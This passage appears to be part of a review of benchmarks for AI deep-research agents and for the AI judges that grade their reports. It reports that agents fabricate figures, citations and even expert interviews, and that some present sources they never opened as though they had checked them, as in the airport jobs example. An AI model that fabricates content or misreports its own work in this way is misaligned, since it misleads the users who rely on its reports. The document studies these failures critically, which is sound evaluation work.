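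Agents can also get numbers wrong when they are given the data. *MM-ReportBench* checked 200 reports that AI systems had written from supplied tables and found invented or incorrect numbers in 38.5% of them. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), a small study of health questions, found synthesis failures in 18 of 20 sampled logs. It proposes, among other remedies, training models to keep the cautious wording of systematic reviews and to leave out evidence that doesn't fit the question.

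There is also good evidence that agents miss many sources. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best agent, OpenAI's o3, found only 21% of the papers that experts had cited, and more recent agents found at most 25%. Part of this gap may come from the experts' choices of what to include, as with the low recall scores in *DeepResearch Bench II*. But an agent that finds only a fifth of the literature will probably miss important disagreements in the rest, even if it reasons well.

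### FINDER and its fourteen failure modes

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed list of failures. The team, at the Chinese company OPPO, had seven experts rewrite the 100 tasks of the original DeepResearch Bench with detailed requirements for length, scope and format. The resulting benchmark, FINDER, also has 419 checklist items.

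Five language models then read records of the agents' work and described what had gone wrong. The team merged these descriptions into 51 concepts and finally into 14 failure modes, with three experts labelling samples along the way. It calls the result DEFT:

| Group | Failure mode | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (28.14%) | Misunderstanding the request | 10.55% |
| | Lack of analytical depth | 11.09% |
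| | Covering too few sides of the problem | 0.90% |
| | Sticking to a plan that no longer works | 5.60% |
| Retrieval (33.10%) | Gathering too little outside information | 16.30% |
| | Not using important information it had found | 2.26% |
| | Failing to integrate sources consistently | 2.91% |
| | Not distinguishing strong sources from weak ones | 2.91% |
| | Failing to verify sources or data | 8.72% |
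| Generation (38.76%) | Repetitive padding | 2.51% |
| | Poor structure | 2.26% |
| | Wrong format, style or type of content | 10.73% |
| | Lack of rigor, such as unjustified confidence | 4.31% |
| | Fabricated content | 18.95% |

One example from each group shows what these labels mean in practice:

- Reasoning: a task asked for a ranking of the top ten research groups in quantum networks. An agent called AFM explained in detail how to produce such a ranking but didn't name a single group.
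- Retrieval: Gemini's agent estimated the market for the carbon strips through which metro trains draw power. It assumed that trains need new strips about six times a year, a figure from a 2017 report on high-speed rail. It had also found and cited a 2023 paper on strip wear on a Guangzhou metro line, but it didn't use that paper to adjust the figure.
- Generation: in an essay on value investing, Kimi K2 claimed that the investor Duan Yongping's family fund had earned an audited 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023. Such detailed results for a private investor are generally not public, so the figure was probably invented.

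The three groups correspond roughly to the early, middle and late stages of the work, but they don't separate failures neatly by cause. For example, only about half of the retrieval failures are failures to find information. When all the failures are regrouped by cause, 16% involve too little information, 21% involve weak analysis of the information the agent had, and 28% involve fabricated or unchecked content. The remaining 35% mostly involve the request, the plan or the format.

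This division is rough, because one failure can lead to another. Zhang and colleagues found that fabrication tended to occur together with poor information gathering. An agent that can't find a number may make one up, and the error then counts as a generation failure even though it began with the search.

The tasks may also have encouraged fabrication. One task, on power systems, required interviews with five to eight industry experts, which an agent with only a search tool can't conduct. The agent should say so, and inventing the interviews is a serious fault. But fabrication could be less common in everyday use, because ordinary users may rarely ask for things an agent can't do.

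### Failures by agent

Zhang and colleagues give each agent a score for each group of failures, using this formula for 100 tasks:

score = 100 × cos(errors / 100 × 90°)

An agent with no errors scores 100, and one with 100 errors scores 0. The curve hides a lot of errors at the top, since 29 errors still leave a score of 90. Running the formula backwards gives the number of errors per 100 reports:

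| Agent | Reasoning | Retrieval | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 15 | 29 |
| Kimi K2 | 23 | 38 | 87 |
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 23 | 46 | 70 |
| OpenAI (o3) | 47 | 74 | 71 |
| Perplexity | 66 | 59 | 80 |

Kimi K2 made fewer reasoning errors than Gemini but three times as many generation errors, which were its main problem. For o3, retrieval was at least as large a problem as generation. Gemini's counts are less certain than the others because its printed average is 72.89, but its three scores average 92.28.

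The labels can also be wrong. In one failure analysis reprinted in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro marks a plugin called Bases as fabricated, though it is an official plugin released in 2025 for the note-taking program Obsidian. The same analysis dismisses events in July 2025 as "future events", though the paper came out that December. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) describes a similar mistake, in which two AI judges flagged a film's real box-office figure as fabricated because they confused a Chinese unit of 100 million with a billion.

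Some of the 19% for fabrication may therefore be true statements that the labelling models wrongly labelled as fabricated. Such mistakes may be uncommon, since experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed well when they labelled two other agents' reports. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, averaged 0.82 for one agent and 0.85 for the other.

### Two research agents with opposite weaknesses

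Yu and colleagues examined the steps that agents took as well as their final output. They ran two research agents on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench and had GPT-5 label the errors:

| Reports with this error (out of 100) | Open Deep Research, with GPT-5 | Step Deep Research, with Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the retrieved evidence doesn't support | 25 | 80 |
| Drifting away from the request | 51 | 7 |
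| Ignoring contradictions or relying too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
| No error | 44 | 13 |

(A report can have more than one error.)

The most common error in one system was the least common in the other, so no single weakness explains poor reports in general. The two systems use different models and software, and the study can't show which caused the difference in errors. It also can't show how often an agent found too little evidence, because all three error types concern what the agent did with the evidence it had.

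Open Deep Research combined neglected contradictions with unsupported claims more often than chance would predict. Nine of its ten reports that neglected contradictions also had unsupported claims, whereas chance would produce two or three. Yu and colleagues warn that Step Deep Research is especially prone to this combination, but the 18 reports in which it occurred are what chance would produce if 23 reports had one fault and 80 had the other.

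Open Deep Research scored 53.6 on RACE, higher than the reference reports, even though half of its reports had drifted from the request by GPT-5's grading. Either the drift was often minor or RACE is not very sensitive to it.

For short factual questions, the study ran two models, GPT-5-mini and MiroThinker-30B, in the same software. GPT-5-mini's most common fault was stopping too early. It did this on 75 of the 100 tasks in a Chinese search benchmark and answered 41% correctly. MiroThinker stopped too early on one task and answered 73% correctly. On BrowseComp, a set of very hard browsing questions, the main problem for both models was writing useful queries.

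Clumsy use of tools mattered less than stopping too soon. On the GAIA benchmark, 72% of MiroThinker's steps contained an error such as using the wrong tool, but it still answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, 25% of its steps had such an error, but it answered only 17% correctly. Agents can often recover from a bad step if they keep working.

### One airport report, from its sources to its job estimate

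One of the reports in the study responds to a request for evidence on whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year can have significant, measurable effects on the surrounding region. It stayed on topic and included counterevidence and notes on method. The problems were in the evidence and calculations:

1. The agent failed to open many of the sources it cited, including a study of the airport in Dane County. It nevertheless reported that the airport supports 5,512 direct jobs and $425.3 million in wages. It may have invented these figures or taken them from search snippets.
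2. For the airport in Rapid City, a search result put direct spending at $295 million in 2023. The report gave $153 million for direct spending and $188 million for the total impact, without mentioning that another source had a direct figure larger than this total.
3. The report quoted two ratios for estimating employment, 0.0114 jobs per departing seat at "non-hub" airports and 0.005 at "small hub" airports. It used the lower ratio to calculate 182.5 jobs from 36,500 seats.
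4. It then estimated 1,560 jobs for an airport of the size in the request.

GPT-5 marked the last figure as inconsistent, because 500,000 seats would produce 2,500 jobs with one ratio and 5,700 with the other. But the agent may have done a sensible calculation and left out the steps. If half of the 500,000 passengers are departing and planes are 80% full, the airport needs 312,500 departing seats, which gives about 1,560 jobs at 0.005 jobs per seat.

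The choice of ratio would then be the bigger problem. With the other ratio, the same seats would support about 3,560 jobs, more than twice as many. To judge whether the effect is significant, a reader needs to know which ratio applies and why.

All three causes of weak synthesis affected this report. The agent couldn't read important sources, didn't reconcile the figures it had, and presented unread studies as if it had checked them. Better access might have let the agent read those sources, but even without it, the agent could have said which ones it hadn't opened.

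### Specificity, insight and factual accuracy

A report with faults like these can still get a high score for synthesis. *MiroEval* (2026), published in March by the company MiroMind, scores the two separately. One AI judge grades the text for qualities such as coverage and insight, while an AI agent breaks the report into individual claims and checks them against the web. The study tested 13 systems, including three of MiroMind's own, on 70 tasks without attachments. These are six of them:

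| System | Coverage | Insight | Specificity | Synthesis overall | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 (MiroMind) | 80.6 | 80.3 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 81.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 71.7 | 75.7 | 65.4 |
| OpenAI | 78.2 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 73.8 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4 | 76.6 | 64.9 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.3 | 72.0 | 61.1 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 61.2 | 54.8 | 48.1 | 55.4 | 72.6 |

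In *MiroEval*, specificity was the lowest of the five synthesis scores for all 13 systems. The paper takes this to mean that agents cover the right topics without enough detailed evidence. However, the method it describes has no general measure of specificity, only four fixed qualities and one to three that the judge creates for each task, such as "Policy Pragmatism" for a comparison of countries' policies. The specificity score is probably an average of the task-specific qualities, which would mean that agents do worst on the expertise a particular task calls for.

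The systems differed most on insight, meaning analysis that goes beyond the obvious. Their insight scores ranged from 54.8 to 80.3, a spread of 25.5 points. They differed nearly as much on specificity, where the spread was 23.6 points.

Kimi K2.5 had almost the highest insight score but one of the lowest scores for factual accuracy. This is possible because the synthesis judge doesn't check facts. Suppose a report argues that a cheap night tariff makes electric buses the better choice, and works out what would happen if the tariff rose. It could still score highly for insight even if the supplier had abolished the tariff a year earlier.

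Kimi's low score comes partly from claims that couldn't be verified. Of its 5,553 claims, 11% were wrong and 23% could not be confirmed or refuted. Manus made fewer than half as many claims, of which 7% were wrong and 18% were unverifiable. Original analysis may be harder to verify than a figure copied from a website, so this check could lower scores for some of the insight that the other judge rewards. But an agent can score well on insight and still make few factual errors, as OpenAI's did with only 4% of its claims wrong.

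*MiroEval* also compared each report with the agent's record of its research. Most findings in the record appeared in the reports, and OpenAI's agent scored 83.6 on this measure. It scored 59.0 on whether the record supported its report's main conclusions. All 13 systems scored lower on the second measure than on the first. The agents may have invented some conclusions, or may have reached them through reasoning that the record doesn't include.

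MiroMind's own system came first overall, so its lead needs independent confirmation. In a small check, five experts ranked ten systems on five tasks and put the same three at the top.

### Collecting sources and analysing them

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *LiveResearchBench*, describe most systems as "deep searchers" rather than "deep researchers". They tested 17 systems from 2025 on 100 tasks, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. They measured coverage as the share of a task's checklist that a report satisfied. To measure depth, the judges compared each report with one by Open Deep Research running on GPT-5, and scored both out of 5 on each of five qualities, including causal reasoning, criticism and use of evidence.

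The systems with the highest coverage did not produce the deepest analysis. Grok-4 Heavy had the highest coverage score, 89.3, but its analysis was about as deep as that of Open Deep Research, which scored 65.3 for coverage. OpenAI's o3 agent scored 85.0 for coverage but often failed to connect its sources. The two systems that clearly beat the baseline in depth, Gemini's agent and Deerflow+, had coverage scores of 75.8 and 61.6.

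This supports the idea that collecting information and analysing it are different skills, but the scoring may exaggerate the contrast. One of the five qualities scored is how much insight a report contains for its length, which disadvantages long reports with broad coverage. The two winners also ran on models from the same families as the judges, and Wang, Ming and colleagues built Deerflow+ themselves.

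*MiroEval* found a similar pattern in the agents' research. All 13 systems scored higher for breadth of search than for depth of analysis. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest breadth score, 79.1, but scored only 58.8 for depth because it rarely followed up on what it found.

Deep analysis didn't guarantee reliable citations either. Most other systems couldn't beat Open Deep Research in depth, but in its market analyses, an average of 68 citations per report didn't support the claim attached to them. The average for GPT-5 with ordinary web search was 44.

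### The missing error analysis of human reports

None of these studies applied its error analysis to reports by human experts, so the failure rates can't show that experts are better at synthesis. Haque and colleagues compared agents' omissions with passages from analysts' equity reports, but they didn't use the same scheme to count failures in both. In their audit of peer reviews, King and Worthington applied the same check to experts and Claude, and the experts made more factual errors.

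Some of the labels would transfer easily to experts' reports, where a grader could also look for contradictions, unsupported claims and neglected evidence. Labels for the search itself would be harder to apply, because experts seldom record the pages they found but chose not to read. "Misunderstanding the request" makes little sense when the expert chose the question. DEFT's categories also come entirely from agents' failures, so a fair comparison would need to start with a sample of human reports too, in case experts fail in ways that the list leaves out.

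## Whether graders can recognise depth and sound reasoning

A gap between two reports' scores for depth may come from the grader rather than the reports. Experts agree well on whether a report contains a particular fact, but without guidance they agree much less on which of two reports is more logical. AI judges come fairly close to experts' overall marks if a specialist has told them what to look for, but padding, extra headings and the word "evidence" can still mislead them. All the checks of AI judges below used only reports by AI systems, as with RACE and the equity reports.

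### Telling the judge what an expert would look for

An AI judge may not know enough about a subject to notice a subtle error in it. To address this, *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge, GPT-5.2, a specialist's list of what an adequate expert report on each task would contain. The tasks are based on 50 questions in 13 fields from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with short answers. Specialists turned each question into a request for a report. The judge marks every report from 1 to 10 on the same 101 criteria, of which 66 concern whether the report covers something and 35 concern how well it does so.

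One task is about value iteration, a method that finds the best course of action by repeatedly improving its estimates. The specialist's list requires the report to prove that the estimates still converge when rewards are negative, as long as the rewards are bounded. A judge who didn't know this might give high marks to a fluent report that claimed the opposite. But the list also requires an example in which rounding errors or poor scaling cause trouble, which a good report could reasonably leave out. Expert guidance therefore has some of the same answer-key problem as DeepResearch Bench II.

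These are some of the scores, all for systems from 2025:

| System | Meeting the request | Analytical soundness | Structure | Format and style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro agent | 4.66 | 5.56 | 6.53 | 7.41 |
| OpenAI's agent | 4.79 | 5.33 | 6.49 | 7.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 agent | 4.51 | 5.31 | 5.89 | 7.17 |
| Qwen3-235B agent | 4.22 | 4.80 | 5.12 | 7.05 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning but no search | 5.54 | 6.21 | 7.20 | 8.02 |

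The agents' reports scored about two points lower for analytical soundness than for format. Reports by experts might show the same gap, since format is easier to get right, but Han and colleagues didn't score any reports by people.

Reports scored particularly low on stating their scope. They often failed to state what they covered, what they left out and the assumptions behind those choices. This is a real fault, because a bus report that assumes flat routes without saying so could easily mislead a council. But a client could add one sentence to the request asking for a statement of scope, just as they could for the missing scenarios in the equity reports.

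The agents did better in AI, engineering and psychology than in history and physics. These differences may partly reflect how demanding each specialist was, because each field had only about four tasks and each task had its own list.

Models that reasoned without searching wrote sounder analyses than research agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.74 without search and 5.56 as an agent, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.70 and 5.31. Han and colleagues suggest that a lot of outside information can make an argument less clear. The choice of questions may also matter, because many exam questions depend on theory that a model already knows.

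### How closely the judges matched experts

To check the method, two experts in the relevant field each gave 45 reports an overall mark from 1 to 5, taking an average of an hour and a half per report. Five AI judges then marked the same reports, with more help at each stage:

| What the judges received | Correlation with experts | Same choice as experts between two reports | Agreement among the five judges (alpha) |
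|---|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall mark | 0.63 | 68% | 0.46 |
| Five headings to mark separately | 0.66 | 77% | 0.32 |
| Detailed criteria as well | 0.64 | 76% | 0.33 |
| Expert guidance as well | 0.73 | 84% | 0.55 |
| One expert compared with the other | 0.81 | 79% | |

Nearly all the improvement in correlation came from the expert guidance. Adding detailed criteria without the guidance didn't help, probably because a longer checklist doesn't supply knowledge of the subject. Removing the criteria from the full method did lower the correlation, so they helped when combined with the guidance.

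The difference between 0.73 and 0.81 slightly understates how far the AI judges fell short. Their marks were compared with the average of two experts' marks, which is more reliable than one expert's marks. If a third expert agreed with each of the first two as well as they agreed with each other, the third expert's marks would have a correlation of about 0.85 with that average.

All these figures are rough because Han and colleagues calculated each correlation from only three reports on a single task, then averaged over 15 tasks. With three reports and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. More importantly, the experts gave no separate marks for analysis, so the check supports the judges' ratings of overall quality but doesn't show whether a 5.3 for analytical soundness is right.

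### Eight parts of logical quality

Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, had people judge the reasoning itself. They define logical quality by whether a reader can trace, understand and verify the analysis, and they leave out factual accuracy. Trained annotators compared pairs of reports on eight aspects:

| Aspect | What a good report does | Annotators' agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
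| Alignment and clarity | Takes a clear position that answers the question | 0.71 |
| Global coherence | Gives each section a role in the argument | 0.72 |
| Internal consistency | Keeps definitions, premises and numbers compatible | 0.42 |
| Introduction of concepts | Explains new ideas before using them | 0.76 |
| Local coherence | Connects each step to the next | 0.68 |
| Evidence | Supports its main claims with specific, relevant evidence | 0.78 |
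| Warrants | Explains why the evidence supports the conclusion | 0.73 |
| Qualifiers | States limits, uncertainty and alternatives | 0.74 |

The term "warrant" comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. Suppose the bus report says that electricity is cheap at night and concludes that running costs will fall. That conclusion follows only if the buses will charge at night, and this assumption is the warrant.

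Consistency had by far the lowest agreement, perhaps because contradictions can be spread over several paragraphs. One report on social classes in China put 1% of households in one class, 10% in the next and 45% in the one after. It then put about 80 million households, or 25% by its own figures, in another class, and another 25% in the lowest four classes combined. These shares add up to 106% without counting the richest class. Each figure looks reasonable on its own, so a reader has to add them up to notice the problem.

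The annotators agreed well on warrants, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure depth. The AI judges in RubricAtlas agreed only weakly on flaws in reasoning, but they had the harder task of deciding whether a single report was flawed. The annotators only had to say which of two reports was better.

The annotators also had a lot of help. For each pair, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote a rubric with a question for each aspect, examples of good and bad answers, and pointers to the relevant passages. On a sample of 200 pairs, Zhao and colleagues tested how much this mattered for the overall choice:

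| What the annotators received | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 70% | 0.37 |
| General definitions of the eight aspects | 79% | 0.67 |
| A rubric written for the pair | 82% | 0.71 |

Without a rubric, trained annotators often disagreed about which report was better. In studies that rely on readers' choices, a preference for one report may therefore depend as much on the reader as on the report's reasoning.

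The increase in kappa overstates how much agreement improved, because much of it comes from a change in how annotators used the answers. These figures imply that chance agreement fell from about 53% with no rubric to 37% with a tailored one. Chance agreement can't be below 50% when graders use only two answers, so annotators with a tailored rubric must have called many pairs a tie. Annotators who read the same rubric may also agree partly because they looked at the same passages.

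### How AI judges compared with the annotators

For the main test, three annotators compared each of 1,572 pairs of AI reports, and the majority decided the label. An AI judge then saw each pair in both orders and succeeded only if it chose the annotators' preferred report both times. Random guessing would succeed at most 25% of the time.

| Judge | Questions from Zhihu (1,170 pairs) | Questions from Quora (300 pairs) |
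|---|---|---|
| LogicJudge | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 | 71.6% | 70.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.8% | 34.0% |

(Zhihu and Quora are question-and-answer sites, in Chinese and English.)

The best judges matched the annotators in about three quarters of cases. GPT-4.1 did nearly as well as GPT-5 on one site and very badly on the other, so a judge that works well on one kind of question may fail on another. More reasoning didn't reliably help. With thinking mode on, Gemini 2.5 Pro's result fell from 74.0% to 41.9% on Zhihu, but by only two points on Quora.

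Zhao and colleagues trained LogicJudge themselves, using pairs on which o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all agreed. It could therefore have learned any mistakes the three models share. On Zhihu, it was only one point better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Why agreement on rankings doesn't validate a depth score

*DRBench Pro* did ask people about depth directly. Its team took 72 reports by six agents from July and August 2026, covering 12 tasks. Three annotators from a pool of ten at PhD level rated every report on a task for breadth, depth and overall quality, without knowing which agent had written it. The team then compared the order of the six reports with the order from its automatic scores:

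| Quality | Kendall's tau | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Depth | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Overall | 0.75 | 0.83 |

With six reports, a tau of 0.73 typically means that two of the 15 pairs are reversed. This is good agreement, but the automatic score measures a narrow kind of depth. For example, one task is about the history of roguelikes, a video game genre. A report gains depth by naming *Rogue* as the game that started the genre, then explaining that death in *Rogue* is permanent, then adding that players cheated by copying their saved games. It could do all this without explaining why permanent death made the game appealing.

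The annotators' depth ratings may reflect the same chains of facts, or a general impression that a report is good. The study compares the depth score only with ratings of depth. If the breadth score predicted those ratings equally well, both scores might measure overall quality.

*LifeSearch* found an even higher rank correlation, 0.89, between its annotators and its automatic score, using seven agents on 30 tasks. The two rankings matched for the top four agents. The annotators put the automatic score's fifth-placed agent last, which moved the other two up one place. But they ranked the reports by accuracy, completeness and formatting, so this result doesn't directly test whether graders can recognise depth.

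A grader can also achieve a high rank correlation without measuring the right thing, because stronger agents tend to be better at many things. Across all 12 agents in *LifeSearch*, the number of steps an agent took had a rank correlation of 0.76 with its score. A grader that only counted steps would therefore look fairly accurate.

The problem is worse when the comparison includes people. Suppose experts would give three agents' reports 50, 55 and 60 for depth and a human analyst's report 70. An AI judge gives the agents' reports 52, 58 and 61, but gives the analyst's only 56 because it leaves some obvious steps unstated. The analyst drops from first place to third, but a check that includes only agents can't detect this because the judge ranks the agents in the same order as the experts.

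Running the same judge several times does little to improve its accuracy. In *LifeSearch*, Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning gave the same answer in all three runs for 99.0% of 402 criteria, but agreed with the human labels only 75.6% of the time. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with them 84.3% of the time, and a majority vote of its three runs raised this by less than 0.1 percentage points.

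### Length

Zhao and colleagues altered 300 reports to see what misleads AI judges, then asked the judges to choose between the original and the altered version. Some changes were cosmetic, and two annotators checked that these changes left the argument intact. Padding a report with repeated points misled the judges most consistently. LogicJudge was fairly resistant to most of the changes, but padding affected it too.

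Other tests found little or no such bias. Across 800 reports, Han and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between length and score. In RubricAtlas, irrelevant padding had no clear effect. The form of the question may explain the difference. A judge choosing between two equally logical reports may choose by length, while a judge looking for specific content has less reason to do so.

In *LifeSearch*, agents that wrote longer reports tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60, but its criteria reward details, which take up space. *DRBench Pro* tested the effect of length by rerunning seven models on 24 tasks with a target of 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank from about 2,250 words to 1,200, and its score fell from 49.1 to 43.3. The top three models remained the same, but their order changed.

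A bias toward length favours whichever side writes more. In the OpenScholar study, that was the AI, but the same bias would favour human experts if graders compared a 40-page professional report with a short AI summary.

### Headings, labels and missing steps

Adding headings and numbering also swayed some judges, as did labelling existing statements as "evidence". Stock phrases about uncertainty had the least effect. Agents can easily add all these features, so this bias would probably favour them in a comparison of plain text. Experts could benefit instead if the grader sees the finished layout and charts, as in FinResearchBench. Polish can sway human graders too, as it did in GDPval.

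Zhao and colleagues also introduced real defects into reports, for example by removing a warrant, to see whether judges would mark them down. OpenAI's o3 often didn't lower its score when a warrant was missing or when neighbouring sentences no longer fitted together. Zhao and colleagues suspect that reasoning models work out the missing step themselves and then treat it as part of the report.

For example, a report on machines that break open cells for laboratory work said that growth in the biomedical industry had raised demand for the machines, but not which kinds of work had grown or why they needed more machines. A judge that knows some biology could fill in a plausible explanation, even if the writer never had one.

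A judge that fills in missing steps favours whichever report leaves out more of them. Experts may skip steps that their usual readers already know, while agents may skip steps they never worked out. A lenient judge accepts both kinds of omission, and a strict one penalises both.

A judge who doesn't know the subject can also favour either side. Such a judge misses errors, which helps the side that makes more of them, but can miss the value of an unusual insight too. If experts have more such insights, an AI judge without guidance will understate their lead.

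### The judge's own model family

Judges may also prefer reports by models from their own company, but the evidence is mixed and mostly indirect. GPT-5.2, the judge in *DEER*, gave its highest mark for analytical soundness to GPT-5.2 with reasoning. But among the four models tested without reasoning or search, GPT-5.2 scored lowest, at 4.85. A simple preference for its own style should have raised both scores. GPT-5 also showed no sign of favouring OpenAI's agent when it judged equity reports.

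A preference might instead enter through the tasks and criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 built both for *DRBench Pro*, where Claude Opus 5 came first. The team then had another company's model, Kimi K2.6, build a new version, and compared four models on ten tasks from each version. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 was 2.6 points on the new version, down from 5.6 on the original. Ten tasks are too few to be sure that the change of builder reduced the lead.

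A judge's bias towards one AI company over another matters less when agents are compared with people. A bias towards AI writing in general would still favour the agents, but the rewriting test in the Harvard study of peer reviews found no such stylistic bias in GPT-5.5.

A direct test would be fairly easy. Han and colleagues compared five judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all marked the same reports, including some by those companies' agents. Their marks could show whether each judge gives its own company's agent higher marks than the other judges do. Adding a few experts' reports on the same tasks, with separate marks for depth from human specialists, would show whether the judges apply the same standard to human and AI reports.
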